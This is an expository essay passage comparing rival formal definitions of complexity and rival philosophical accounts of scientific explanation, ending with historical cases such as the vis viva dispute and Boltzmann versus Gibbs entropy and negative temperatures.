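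Bennett wanted a measure that rises as a system organizes itself. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he rejects the ability to carry out any computation as a criterion, because it does not distinguish a system that could behave in complex ways from one that already has. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) sets out a slow growth law for his measure, depth. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Roughly, if a fast process could do this, there would be a fast way to make the deep object, so it would not be deep. Description length obeys no such law, since tossing coins raises it quickly.

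In 1988 Lloyd and Pagels proposed a physical counterpart, thermodynamic depth. It is the entropy of the possible histories h that could have led to the present state s:

D(s) = −k Σ P(h | s) ln P(h | s), where k is Boltzmann's constant.

Without the constant and with base-2 logarithms, a state with eight equally likely histories has a depth of 3 bits. But the definition does not specify how far back the histories go, and noise again scores high. Suppose a coin is tossed every second and now shows heads. The previous ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely histories, which gives a depth of 10 bits, and going back a hundred tosses gives 100 bits. A light that switches on and off every second has only one possible history, so its depth is 0. James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 1999 that the rate at which thermodynamic depth grows is an entropy rate. Wiesner and Ladyman conclude that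 thermodynamic depth measures disorder, although it was meant to measure history.

### Separating pattern from noise

Moshe Koppel's sophistication, from 1987, splits the description of a string into a program p for the pattern and data d for everything else. In the simplified version that Antunes and colleagues use,

soph_c(x) = the length of the shortest p that prints x from some d, where p and d together are at most K(x) + c bits long and p stops whatever data it receives.

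Suppose someone tosses a coin 500,000 times and writes each result twice. The program p can be "write each bit twice" and the data can be the 500,000 results. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is about 500,000 bits, but its sophistication is tiny. For a million ordinary coin tosses, p can be "print the data", so noise also has little sophistication. The program must always stop. Otherwise p could be "run the data as a program", which works for every string, and no string would be sophisticated.

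Effective complexity uses probability distributions instead of programs that take data. Gell-Mann and Lloyd describe it informally as the length of a highly compressed description of something's regularities. Ay and colleagues made this exact by treating a distribution E as a theory of where x came from. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that calculates E, and H(E) the entropy of E. A theory is good if x is a typical outcome of E and the total K(E) + H(E) is close to K(x). The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

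For the million coin tosses, one good theory makes all million-bit strings equally likely. It takes a few bits to describe and has an entropy of a million bits. Another gives probability 1 to the string that occurred, so it takes about a million bits to describe and has no entropy. Description length and entropy add up to nearly the same total for both theories, but the first is much simpler, so the effective complexity is low. It is also low for the string of ones, because a theory that allows only ones is simple and has no entropy.

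In practice, someone has to decide which of a system's regularities count toward its effective complexity. Lloyd's example is a car, whose effective complexity is roughly the length of its blueprints and the instructions for making its parts, without the position of every atom. This works because everyone knows what a car is for. Wiesner and Ladyman think the definition leaves too much unspecified to be practical for a rain forest.

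### Measuring memory

Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced statistical complexity in 1989 as a measure of processes that produce symbols one after another. Two pasts belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for what comes next. Statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of these states, weighted by how often the process is in each one. It measures how much information about the past is needed for ideal prediction. The entropy rate measures how unpredictable each new symbol remains even with that information.

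For a fair coin, every past gives the same prediction, so there is only one state and the statistical complexity is 0 bits. The entropy rate is 1 bit per symbol. For the alternating sequence 0101…, predicting the next symbol requires knowing whether the last one was 0 or 1. These two states are equally common, so the statistical complexity is 1 bit, while the entropy rate is 0.

In a third process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and after a 1 either symbol is equally likely. The predictor again has to remember the last symbol. If a is the proportion of 1s, the proportion of 0s is a/2, because a 0 follows half of the 1s and never follows a 0. The two proportions add up to 1, so a = 2/3. The statistical complexity is

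−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The next symbol has 1 bit of entropy after a 1 and none after a 0, so the entropy rate is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(0) = 2/3 bit per symbol.

| Process | Statistical complexity | Entropy rate | Information the past gives about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 always followed by 1 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |

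In each row, the number in the last column is never larger than the one in the first column of numbers. This is a bridge theorem, and it makes intuitive sense because a process must store at least as much information as it passes from its past to its future.

Crutchfield wrote that ideal randomness has no statistical complexity, simple periodic processes have little, and complex processes lie between these extremes. Wiesner and Ladyman object that the measure rises with order. A sequence that endlessly repeats 00010111 has eight equally common states and a statistical complexity of 3 bits. No process with eight states can score higher, and random errors generally lower the score. They make a similar objection to effective complexity. Both objections are correct, but the measures rise with the amount of pattern, not with regularity alone, since an endless row of ones still scores 0.

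### When depth and sophistication agree

Antunes and colleagues proved that logical depth and sophistication nearly coincide once depth is converted into bits, although depth measures running time and sophistication measures program length. Lloyd put the two in different groups in his list, with depth under difficulty of creation and sophistication under degree of organization.

The conversion replaces a running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long and then stops. If some 300-bit program runs that long before stopping and no shorter one does, the scaled depth is 300 bits. The theorem is that for some constant e, all sufficiently long strings x and every allowance c,

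scaled depth of x with allowance c + e log|x| ≤ soph_c(x) + e log|x|,

where |x| is the length of x, and that the same holds with the two measures exchanged.

To prove the first inequality, Antunes and colleagues start with a pattern program p for x. Since p stops on all data, a program only slightly longer than p can run p on every data string of the right length and find the longest running time. It can then run for at least that long, which is long enough for p to print x. The scaled depth of x is therefore at most slightly greater than the length of p.

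For the other inequality, suppose a nearly shortest program for x has k bits and stops no later than the slowest l-bit program that stops. Antunes and colleagues list the outputs of all k-bit programs in the order in which the programs stop, and draw a line each time an l-bit program stops. There are at most 2ˡ lines, so about l bits are enough to identify the section that contains x. That section is the pattern, and the position of x in it is the data. Long sections are rare, so the two parts together need only slightly more than k bits.

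Effective complexity also agrees with scaled depth, up to logarithmic terms. Ay and colleagues had shown that a string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have an astronomically large depth, and the theorem of Antunes and colleagues supplies the converse. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, adds that it makes little difference whether patterns take the form of sets, probability distributions or programs that always stop. These measures come much closer to converging than the rival formulas for entropy, which rank the same distributions differently. This agreement is the best support for Lloyd's comparison with Maxwell.

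### How far the agreement goes

The agreement requires a shift in precision, because the theorem compares depth at one allowance with sophistication at a slightly different one. This shift matters because sophistication can drop sharply when the allowance rises slightly. Antunes and colleagues proved that for any large c there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the allowance rises from c to c + e log c, for some constant e. A million-bit string can therefore lose 750,000 bits of sophistication through a change in c that does not depend on the string's length. The same holds for any fraction below 1 if the allowance rises a little more. A string's sophistication is therefore a function of the allowance.

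The logarithmic terms can't be reduced to a constant either. Some long strings have a scaled depth of nearly their full length but a sophistication below a fixed bound. Even for ordinary strings, the margin can be too wide to be useful. The logarithm of a million is about 20, which is as large as the scaled depth of the table of programs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that sophistication will distinguish that table from a row of ones.

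Bédard found that the equivalence also fails when one string is measured relative to another. One example is a certain kind of 1,000-bit string, with a complexity of 700 bits, cut in half. Someone who already has the first half needs only about 200 more bits to specify the second, so the second half's sophistication relative to the first is at most about 200. But any program that uses the first half to print the second, and is much shorter than the second half, has to run for an extremely long time, and the relative scaled depth is about 700.

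Converting time to bits also hides nearly every difference in running time that a scientist could observe. If one computation takes T steps and another takes 2^T, their scaled depths differ by at most a constant. Four billion years of evolution is a short computation on this scale, because a small program can count far past the number of molecular events involved. If a computer could in principle simulate that history, then by the slow growth law a bacterium is almost certainly shallow compared with the length of its description, and by the theorem it is also unsophisticated.

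Lloyd expects a bacterium's effective complexity to be very large, because he counts much of its DNA as pattern. This conflicts with the equivalence because the equivalence covers a version of effective complexity that doesn't limit how long a theory's calculations can take, while Gell-Mann and Lloyd had suggested such a limit. Unlike Maxwell's equations, which unified quantities that physicists could already measure and predicted electromagnetic waves, the theorem about depth and sophistication unifies quantities that no program can calculate in general. It is least informative about the objects that made people want a measure of complexity.

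### What people have done with the measures

Feldman (2006) complains that logical depth, sophistication and effective complexity are all uncomputable. They also assume the most powerful kind of computer, so they cannot distinguish systems that a much simpler machine could describe. The main results from these measures have been theorems. Antunes and colleagues, for example, cite one about NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If all of NP could be reduced to a sequence whose beginnings are all shallow, an infinite hierarchy of problem classes would collapse to finitely many levels, which most complexity theorists think does not happen.

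Researchers have used statistical complexity more in empirical work, because they can estimate it from data. Wiesner and Ladyman list applications to the shapes of proteins, atmospheric turbulence and self-organization in cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). Shalizi's *Complexity Measures* (1999), a web page last updated in 2025, adds recordings from rat neurons. Shalizi, who helped develop the measure, is scathing about most of the others, saying that nobody can calculate them for anything of interest and that they are almost never related to any other variable. This is a fair test of usefulness, and thermodynamic depth fails it, partly because of Shalizi's own proof. Logical depth does rather better, since it has a growth law and a theorem connecting it with sophistication.

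The most widely used measures are simpler. Dehghani notes in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) that researchers often use the output of a file compressor as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Physiologists use sample entropy to study heartbeats. They count the pairs of short stretches in a recording that match, then count how many still match one beat later. If 100 pairs match and 50 still match one beat later, the sample entropy is ln(100/50), or about 0.69. A perfectly regular heartbeat scores 0. Like Kolmogorov complexity, these measures give high scores to noise, which is not a problem when the purpose is to detect a change in regularity.

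Other questions do need an agreed measure. Shalizi asks whether humans are more complex than whales or termite mounds, whether any organism is more complex than a hurricane, and whether life has tended to become more complex over time. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, also warns that the lack of a definition may be a problem for questions about the evolution of complexity. Biologists can test whether genomes have grown longer or bodies have gained more cell types, but life may have become more complex by one of these measures and not by the other.

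### Complexity as several features

*What is a Complex System?* (2013), by the philosopher James Ladyman with James Lambert and Karoline Wiesner, looks for what complex systems have in common. It argues that statistical complexity best captures the order such systems produce, but it characterizes complexity itself by a list of qualitative conditions. It acknowledges that these conditions might not be sufficient even together.

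Wiesner and Ladyman later argued that complexity is a collection of features and that no measure can capture it as such. Some features are conditions for complexity: many parts, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to the environment. Others are products, such as self-organization, memory, modularity, and adaptive behavior. A complex system has all of the conditions and at least one product. Researchers can measure whichever feature they care about. In one experiment, researchers recorded a neuron in a fly's visual system with and without a moving image, and used the difference in entropy to measure how much the image reduced the disorder of the signal.

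This explains why Pagels's handheld device was a bad idea. If one system has more memory and another is more modular, nothing in the concept determines which is more complex. The account also gives complexity a shared core, but that core only helps decide whether a system is complex, not how complex it is. The account explains the equivalence theorem less well. Wiesner and Ladyman classify effective complexity as a measure of order, and logical depth as a measure of both order and history, yet in single strings the two rise and fall together, at least on the rescaled and very coarse scale. Some of the features are evidently less independent than one would expect from their names.

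### The dispute over assembly theory

Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues developed assembly theory to detect the effects of evolution and other kinds of selection. Its assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. The string ABABABAB has an index of 3, because one can make AB, join two copies to get ABAB, and join two copies of that. A string of eight different letters has an index of 7. The theory combines the index with the number of copies of an object in a sample, because a single complicated molecule could form by accident, but many identical copies suggest that something keeps making them.

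Critics reply that the index is an old measure under a new name. Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression, the method behind ZIP files, also saves space by reusing stretches that have occurred before. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the index belongs to this family and is only a loose upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant by Naive Statistical Algorithms* (2024) uses such compression to prove that the index is equivalent to Shannon entropy, and reports that ordinary compression gives the same or better results on the data that assembly theorists had used.

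Defenders of the theory deny that their index is a compression measure. They point out that finding the exact index is intractable, whereas the usual compression methods are fast, and that the index can differ from both entropy and compressed length on particular strings. For instance, ABABABAB and ABBABAAB each contain four As and four Bs, so they have the same entropy when it is calculated from letter frequencies, but their assembly indices are 3 and 5. They also regard the index as a measure of how much construction an object required, not of how briefly someone can describe it.

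The two sides use "equivalent" differently. The critics' proof concerns what happens as strings grow longer, and two measures can agree in that limit while ranking short strings differently. Assembly theorists mostly study small molecules, and in a 2021 experiment they took an index above about 15 as a sign of life. Agreement on very long strings is therefore little evidence that the measures agree on small molecules. The index is intractable to calculate, but that does not necessarily make it more informative.

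The critics' comparison on the same data is more damaging because it concerns the molecules themselves. If a file compressor separates living from nonliving samples as well as the assembly index does, the index adds nothing for that purpose, even if the two measures are not equivalent. The argument from copy number would still hold, since it works with any measure that gives low scores to objects likely to form by chance.

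## Scientific explanation: rival accounts without a shared core

The rival measures of complexity are mathematical quantities, so people can at least prove theorems about how they are related. Scientists have been explaining things successfully for centuries, but most philosophical accounts of scientific explanation are not exact enough for such proofs, and they have hardly any requirements in common.

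These accounts concern explanations of why something happens, such as why the dinosaurs died out or why monopolies charge more than competing firms. They leave aside other uses of "explain", such as explaining how to bake a pie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that most philosophers who proposed these accounts agreed that a set of claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. For example, a bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it. The philosophers disagreed about what else an explanation needs.

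### Deriving an event from laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the deductive-nomological account. It requires an explanation to be a valid argument with true premises, including at least one law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and an earlier position and velocity. Hempel thought such an argument helps people understand an event by showing that it was to be expected.

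The best-known counterexample, which Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, credits to Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole and its shadow. If the pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ.

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-meter pole casts a 10-meter shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But someone can also use the same law, in the form h = s tan θ, to derive the pole's height from the shadow's length. This derivation meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, yet few people would accept it as an explanation of why the pole is 10 meters tall.

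In 1962 Hempel added an account of how to explain events that laws make only probable. It requires the premises of an explanation to make the event highly probable. Michael Scriven had already published a difficult case for this requirement in 1959. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people whose syphilis goes untreated, and in only about 25 percent of them. A doctor will explain a patient's paresis by the untreated syphilis, but Hempel's account rules this out because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

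### Relevance, causes and unification

In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon replaced high probability with statistical relevance. Within a population A, a factor C is relevant to B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain why someone has B, a researcher divides the population into groups with different probabilities of B, until no relevant factor would divide them further. The explanation consists of the overall probability of B, its probability in each group, and the person's group.

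Suppose 2 percent of a population have untreated syphilis, 25 percent of that group develop paresis, and no one else does. The probability of paresis is then 0.5 percent in the whole population. If no other factor affects the risk, then on Salmon's account these probabilities explain why one untreated patient developed paresis. They also explain why another did not, a consequence Salmon accepted.

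The statistical relevance account also rules out irrelevant premises. If someone casts a spell on a sample of salt and puts it in water, the law "all salt under a spell dissolves in water" allows a deductive-nomological explanation of why it dissolved. Since salt dissolves just as reliably without a spell, the spell is statistically irrelevant. But the account does not solve the flagpole problem, because relevance works in both directions. If tall poles are more likely than other poles to have long shadows, then poles with long shadows are more likely than others to be tall.

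By 1984 Salmon had given up on purely statistical accounts. On his causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that led to an event. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, but if someone distorts a moving shadow at one point, the distortion doesn't travel with it. Sunlight strikes the pole and doesn't reach the ground behind it, which explains the shadow but not the pole. An explanation of paresis follows the infection from its early stages until it damages the brain.

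This account gives the expected answers, but it has trouble with events that happen because something is absent, and strictly speaking a shadow is an absence of light. It also doesn't identify which features of a process matter. A billiard ball carries both momentum and chalk marks into a collision, and the account gives no reason to cite the momentum rather than the chalk marks. Nobody could trace some 6 × 10²³ molecules in a container of gas, and even a complete trace would not show that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same pressure.

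Philip Kitcher's 1989 unificationist account requires an explanation to belong to the system of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns of reasoning. Without starting from causes, it implies that a pole's shadow doesn't explain the pole's size. People already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and stars by how they formed and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give no new conclusions, and replacing the existing pattern with it would leave out everything without a suitable shadow.

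Kitcher's solution is ingenious, but it depends on shadows being a poor source of information about sizes. Eric Barnes pointed out in 1992 that Newton's laws let astronomers derive the planets' earlier positions from later ones as easily as the reverse. The two patterns of derivation unify equally well, though people ordinarily think that only the earlier positions explain the later ones. Kitcher also held that all explanation is, in a certain sense, deductive. Nobody can deduce paresis from untreated syphilis, so on his view the syphilis seems to be at most part of an explanation.

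### Interventions and questions

James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account requires an explanation to show how the outcome would change if someone changed the factors it cites. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. When the sun is at 45 degrees, replacing a 10-meter pole with a 12-meter one lengthens the shadow to 12 meters, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole. The pole's height therefore helps explain the shadow's length, but not the reverse. Similarly, if treating a patient's syphilis with penicillin would have reduced the risk of paresis from 25 percent to about zero, the lack of treatment helps explain why the patient developed paresis.

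Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account of 1980 treats an explanation as an answer to a question. The context determines which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what kind of information is relevant. For example, untreated syphilis is a good answer to why a patient developed paresis when a healthy neighbor didn't, but it doesn't explain why that patient developed paresis when another patient with untreated syphilis didn't.

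Van Fraassen describes a tower built to cast a shadow of a certain length, and concludes that in this context the shadow explains the tower's height. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's desire for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. They are right, because the desire would explain the height even if clouds had hidden the sun ever since the tower went up. They also objected that van Fraassen set no limit on what could count as relevant, so the positions of the stars could explain the time of someone's death. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out such influences, but this doesn't help when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something.

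| Account | Does the pole's height explain the shadow? | Does the shadow explain the pole's height? | Does untreated syphilis explain paresis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological, with Hempel's statistical version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical relevance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal-mechanical | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unificationist | Yes | No | At most in part |
| Interventionist | Yes | No | Yes |
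| Pragmatic | Yes, in ordinary contexts | In some contexts | For some questions |

All six accounts give the same answer in the first column, but for different reasons. The closest they come to a common requirement is that the facts cited in an explanation must be true. Kitcher's account is a partial exception, because he judged explanations relative to the beliefs that scientists accept at a given time. The requirement is also far too weak to be a shared core, because the bird guide satisfies it.

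### Whether the accounts helped anyone explain anything

Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon. Salmon observes that they did not claim to explain the tides scientifically, although they could have made an argument that met the deductive-nomological requirements. Newton later explained the tides by gravity. In 1915 Einstein used general relativity to explain why Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Physicists could recognize these successes without a definition of explanation, so the usefulness of explaining things is not evidence that any of the definitions is useful.

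Each definition has to contribute something of its own. Hempel's definition encouraged people to state the general claims behind an explanation, which makes the explanation easier to test. He argued that even "my knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over" tacitly relies on a law. But a requirement to cite laws suits physics better than biology. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given egg or sperm cell. The law has exceptions, but biologists still use it to explain inheritance.

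Kitcher's account describes how Newton brought the motions of planets and falling bodies under one theory, but Newton did not need the account to do so. Salmon's causal-mechanical account fits the work of biologists who look for mechanisms, but they were already doing that work. Van Fraassen's attention to alternatives does suggest the practical rule of choosing a comparison before looking for a cause. Comparing paresis patients with the general population will point to syphilis, while comparing them with other untreated syphilis patients requires looking for a different cause. But medical researchers also learned to choose comparison groups without this account.

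Interventionism has arguably affected practice the most, because it is closely connected with causal modeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), a substantial part of the recent discussion of causal explanation uses causal models. In such a model, each variable depends on its direct causes, and an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value without changing how the others depend on their causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y after someone brings about X. This can differ from P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X is observed.

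A barometer illustrates the difference. Suppose air pressure is low on 20 percent of days, and storms occur on 70 percent of those days and 10 percent of the others. The barometer gives a low reading on 90 percent of low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 5 percent of the others. After a low reading, the probability of a storm is about 59 percent. But if someone pushes the needle down on a randomly chosen day, the probability is only 22 percent, the same as on any other day. A researcher can calculate this without touching the barometer by averaging over the two possible states of the air pressure:

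P(storm | do(low reading)) = Σ P(storm | low reading, pressure) P(pressure) = (0.7)(0.2) + (0.1)(0.8) = 0.22.

The same formula lets an epidemiologist estimate the effect of a drug that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients. The formula works if the records show how sick each patient was and nothing else influences both treatment and recovery.

Causal modeling also clarifies why statistical relevance isn't enough for explanation. Low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the reading is statistically irrelevant to the storm once we know the pressure. The statistics would follow the same pattern if low readings caused low pressure and low pressure caused storms. In 1990 Thomas Verma and Pearl proved that two causal diagrams without loops imply the same relevance relations exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows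 from two unlinked variables meet at a third. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed methods for inferring from data which causal structures are possible.

Most of these methods are older than Woodward's 2003 book, so they can't be credited to his account. The geneticist Sewall Wright was already using causal diagrams in the 1920s. The methods are also about causation, not explanation as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the causal claims of Newtonian mechanics seem to explain more deeply than "the rock broke the window". A definition of causation does not account for that difference.

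### Counterfactual dependence as a single definition

Someone who thinks explanation has one right definition can reply that the rival accounts describe aspects of a single relation. Alexander Reutlinger develops this idea in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Noncausal Explanations?*, where he proposes that every explanation shows a counterfactual dependence. Roughly, if the facts it cites had been different, the outcome or its probability would have been different too. Laws help to explain because they support such counterfactual claims, and statistical relevance is often a sign that the claims are true. The spell on the salt doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because it would have dissolved without the spell.

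This account, unlike Woodward's account of causal explanation, also covers explanations that cite no causes. In the eighteenth century, nobody could find a walk through Königsberg that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, and Leonhard Euler explained why. A walker who passes through a part of the city enters by one bridge and leaves by another, so every part except the start and the finish must have an even number of bridges. Königsberg had four parts, one with five bridges and three with three, so no such walk was possible. If any one bridge had been missing, only two parts would have had an odd number and the walk would have been possible. The explanation shows how the possibility of a walk depends on the layout of the bridges, though the layout doesn't cause a mathematical impossibility.

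Reutlinger's other main example is physicists' explanation of why very different materials, such as fluids and magnets, behave alike near certain changes of state. This behavior depends on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions, and not on what the materials are made of.

The flagpole problem returns in a new form, however, because if the shadow had been 12 meters long at the same time of day, the pole would presumably have been 12 meters tall. Monists can rule out this dependence of height on shadow by counting only changes that an intervention could make. They can treat the bridges similarly, since a city can make the walk possible by removing a bridge, but nobody can change the bridges by first making the walk possible.

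This solution does not extend to pure mathematics, because nobody can intervene on a number. Some monists instead consider what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, every statement about what would follow from an impossibility is trivially true, so these monists need a different theory. Roski's *Metaphysical explanations and the counterfactual theory of explanation* discusses another apparent exception, grounding explanations, in which one fact holds in virtue of another. For example, "it is raining or snowing" may be true because it is raining. But if it is also snowing, the statement would still be true without the rain. Reutlinger argues that his own theory covers grounding explanations.

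Counterfactual dependence is the most promising single definition, and it covers much more than causal explanation. Woodward and Ross (2025), in *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, accept that if there are noncausal explanations, a better theory of causation will provide only part of a theory of explanation. But Reutlinger's counterfactual proposal would replace the older accounts rather than give them a shared core, since it rejects explanations that some of them allow, such as the one about the spell.

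### The pluralist answer

Pluralists doubt that one definition can suit every science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Chrysostomos Mantzavinos, who holds that different domains have different ideal types of explanation. It also gives the example of health inequalities, which both social and molecular epidemiologists try to explain. Social epidemiologists might cite working conditions while molecular epidemiologists might cite what stress does to cells, and both explanations could be correct.

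This example shows that one phenomenon can have several explanations, but not that the word "explanation" needs several definitions. Both explanations could satisfy Woodward's definition, because better working conditions would improve people's health, and so would a drug that prevented the damage to their cells. A better argument for pluralism is that some requirements are reasonable in one field and unreachable in another. Salmon's statistical account requires groups that no further relevant factor can divide. Physicists may be able to meet this requirement for radioactive atoms, but economists can nearly always find another such factor if they collect more data.

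Pluralists therefore have good reason to let standards vary between fields, but this doesn't justify every answer in the table. Physicists don't accept that a shadow explains the height of a flagpole, so the deductive-nomological account needs correcting even in physics, the science it fits best.

### Weaker evidence than probability or entropy

The history of explanation shows that people can use a concept successfully for centuries without definitions that share any substantial axioms, by relying on agreed examples and arguing about the rest case by case. But it is weak evidence that rival *formal* definitions are harmless, because scientists hardly used the definitions. Insurers calculate with probabilities and engineers with entropies, so it matters to them whether a result holds under another definition. Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit contains no quantity called explanation,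 so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether it counts as one.

Most of the accounts are also not formal definitions. Hempel needed to distinguish laws from accidental truths, such as that all members of a certain school board are bald, but never found a satisfactory way. Kitcher gave no general rule for weighing the number of patterns against the number of conclusions. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from vagueness, which mathematics cannot resolve until someone makes the accounts more exact. Statistical relevance and causal models are exact enough that Verma and Pearl could prove how much one can infer about a causal model from statistical relevance.

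## When rival definitions gave conflicting answers

The rival accounts of explanation did little harm because scientists' calculations did not depend on them. Rival definitions matter more when switching between them changes the conclusion, as with the coin that a researcher would judge fair or unfair depending on the stopping plan. In physics, information theory and criminal justice, people have started from the same numbers and reached opposite conclusions because they defined a word differently.

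### The force of a moving body

In 1644 René Descartes argued that God always preserves the same quantity of motion in the world. He calculated a body's quantity of motion by multiplying its size by its speed, and used the same product to measure its force. If size means mass, a 1-kilogram body moving at 2 meters per second has the same force by this measure as a 2-kilogram body moving at 1 meter per second, because both products equal 2.

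Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked this measure in 1686 with an argument about falling bodies. Shimony's *Leibniz and the vis viva controversy* sets it out step by step. Leibniz assumed that a falling body gains exactly the force it needs to climb back to where it started. He also assumed that raising 1 pound by 4 yards takes as much force as raising 4 pounds by 1 yard. A 1-pound body that has fallen 4 yards must then have the same force as a 4-pound body that has fallen 1 yard. But according to Galileo's law, the lighter body is moving only twice as fast. Its mass times its speed is therefore half that of the heavier body, while mass times speed squared is the same for both. Leibniz later named this second quantity *vis viva*, or living force. By this measure, the 1-kilogram body has a force of 4 and the 2-kilogram body has a force of 2.

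The Abbé Catelan, a follower of Descartes, replied within months. He objected that the lighter body takes twice as long to produce its effect, and argued that mass times speed is the right measure for effects produced in the same time (Le Ru 2021, *Les forces vives de la formation de l'esprit scientifique*).

Both sides had a point, because a moving body has more than one effect. Suppose a constant braking force of 1 newton acts on each of the two bodies. Both stop after 2 seconds, but the 1-kilogram body travels 2 meters before it stops and the 2-kilogram body travels only 1 meter. The mathematician Leonhard Euler explained this in a treatise that he never published, and which Musielak (2022), in *Émilie du Châtelet and Euler*, dates to about 1745. In modern notation, if a force F stops a body of mass m and speed v after a time t and a distance s, then

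mv = Ft and ½mv² = Fs.

Euler thought the dispute arose because people wanted to assign a force to a moving body. Neither quantity can be compared with a force until someone specifies a time or a distance.

Meanwhile the dispute had become public and personal. Émilie du Châtelet, who later translated Newton's *Principia* into French, defended vis viva in a physics textbook in 1740 and criticized Jean-Jacques de Mairan, the secretary of the French Academy of Sciences. Mairan measured a body's force by the momentum it loses in each interval of time as it slows down. The two exchanged open letters in 1741, but Musielak concludes that the letters resolved nothing.

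In 1743 Jean d'Alembert observed that supporters and opponents of vis viva always reach the same solution to a problem in mechanics if they solve it correctly. He concluded that the question of how to measure force was useless to mechanics, and later suggested that the dispute might be merely about words. The solutions do agree, but Le Ru and Shimony both argue that the dispute was about more than words. Le Ru thinks it was mainly about which principles of mechanics are fundamental. Shimony points out that Leibniz had already accepted both vis viva and momentum in papers from the 1690s that remained unpublished until the nineteenth century. Leibniz preferred vis viva because it can never be negative. Opposite momenta can cancel, so a world that conserved only momentum might run down, and he thought such a world unworthy of God.

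The dispute also raised a factual question about what nature conserves. Descartes's quantity ignores direction, and collisions do not always conserve it. Leibniz considered a head-on collision in which a body of mass 3 and speed 2 meets a body of mass 2 and speed 3, and both stop. Their momenta are 6 in opposite directions, so the total is zero before and after. But their vis viva falls from 12 + 18 = 30 to zero. Leibniz suggested that the bodies' tiny parts absorb the lost vis viva, which is roughly what physicists now say about heat, but he had no way to measure this.

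Physicists eventually split "force" into momentum and kinetic energy (half of Leibniz's quantity) and kept the word for Newton's concept. This ended the argument about the word, but showing that energy is conserved when soft bodies collide required a theory of heat. The ambiguity had been easy to miss because momentum and kinetic energy always rank bodies of equal mass in the same order.

### Temperatures below zero

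The definitions of force conflicted in everyday cases, such as a light body and a heavy one. Two definitions of entropy for an isolated system agree so closely in everyday cases that physicists could ignore the difference for a long time. They are

S_B = k ln[ε ω(E)] and S_G = k ln Ω(E).

Physicists name S_B after Ludwig Boltzmann and S_G after J. Willard Gibbs, although S_G differs from the Gibbs entropy that has the same form as Shannon's. The formulas are S_B = k ln[εω(E)] and S_G = k ln Ω(E), where k is Boltzmann's constant, ε is a small fixed amount of energy, ω(E) is the density of states at energy E, and Ω(E) is the number of states with energy E or less. S_B therefore depends on the number of states in a narrow band around E, while S_G also includes every state below it. Either entropy gives an absolute temperature T through 1/T = dS/dE.

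Suppose ten atoms can each have an energy of 0 or 1, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. There are 120 arrangements with a total energy of 7 and 45 with a total energy of 8, so adding a unit of energy lowers the Boltzmann entropy, and the temperature over this step is about −1. But 968 arrangements have a total energy of at most 7 and 1,013 have a total energy of at most 8, so the Gibbs entropy rises and the temperature is about 22. The Gibbs temperature can never be negative, because the number of arrangements at or below a given energy never falls as that energy increases.

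In 1951, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound reported a negative temperature for the spins of atomic nuclei, and in 2013 another group reported one for an ultracold gas. A few months later, Dunkel and Hilbert argued in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013) that such reports depended on the wrong definition of entropy.

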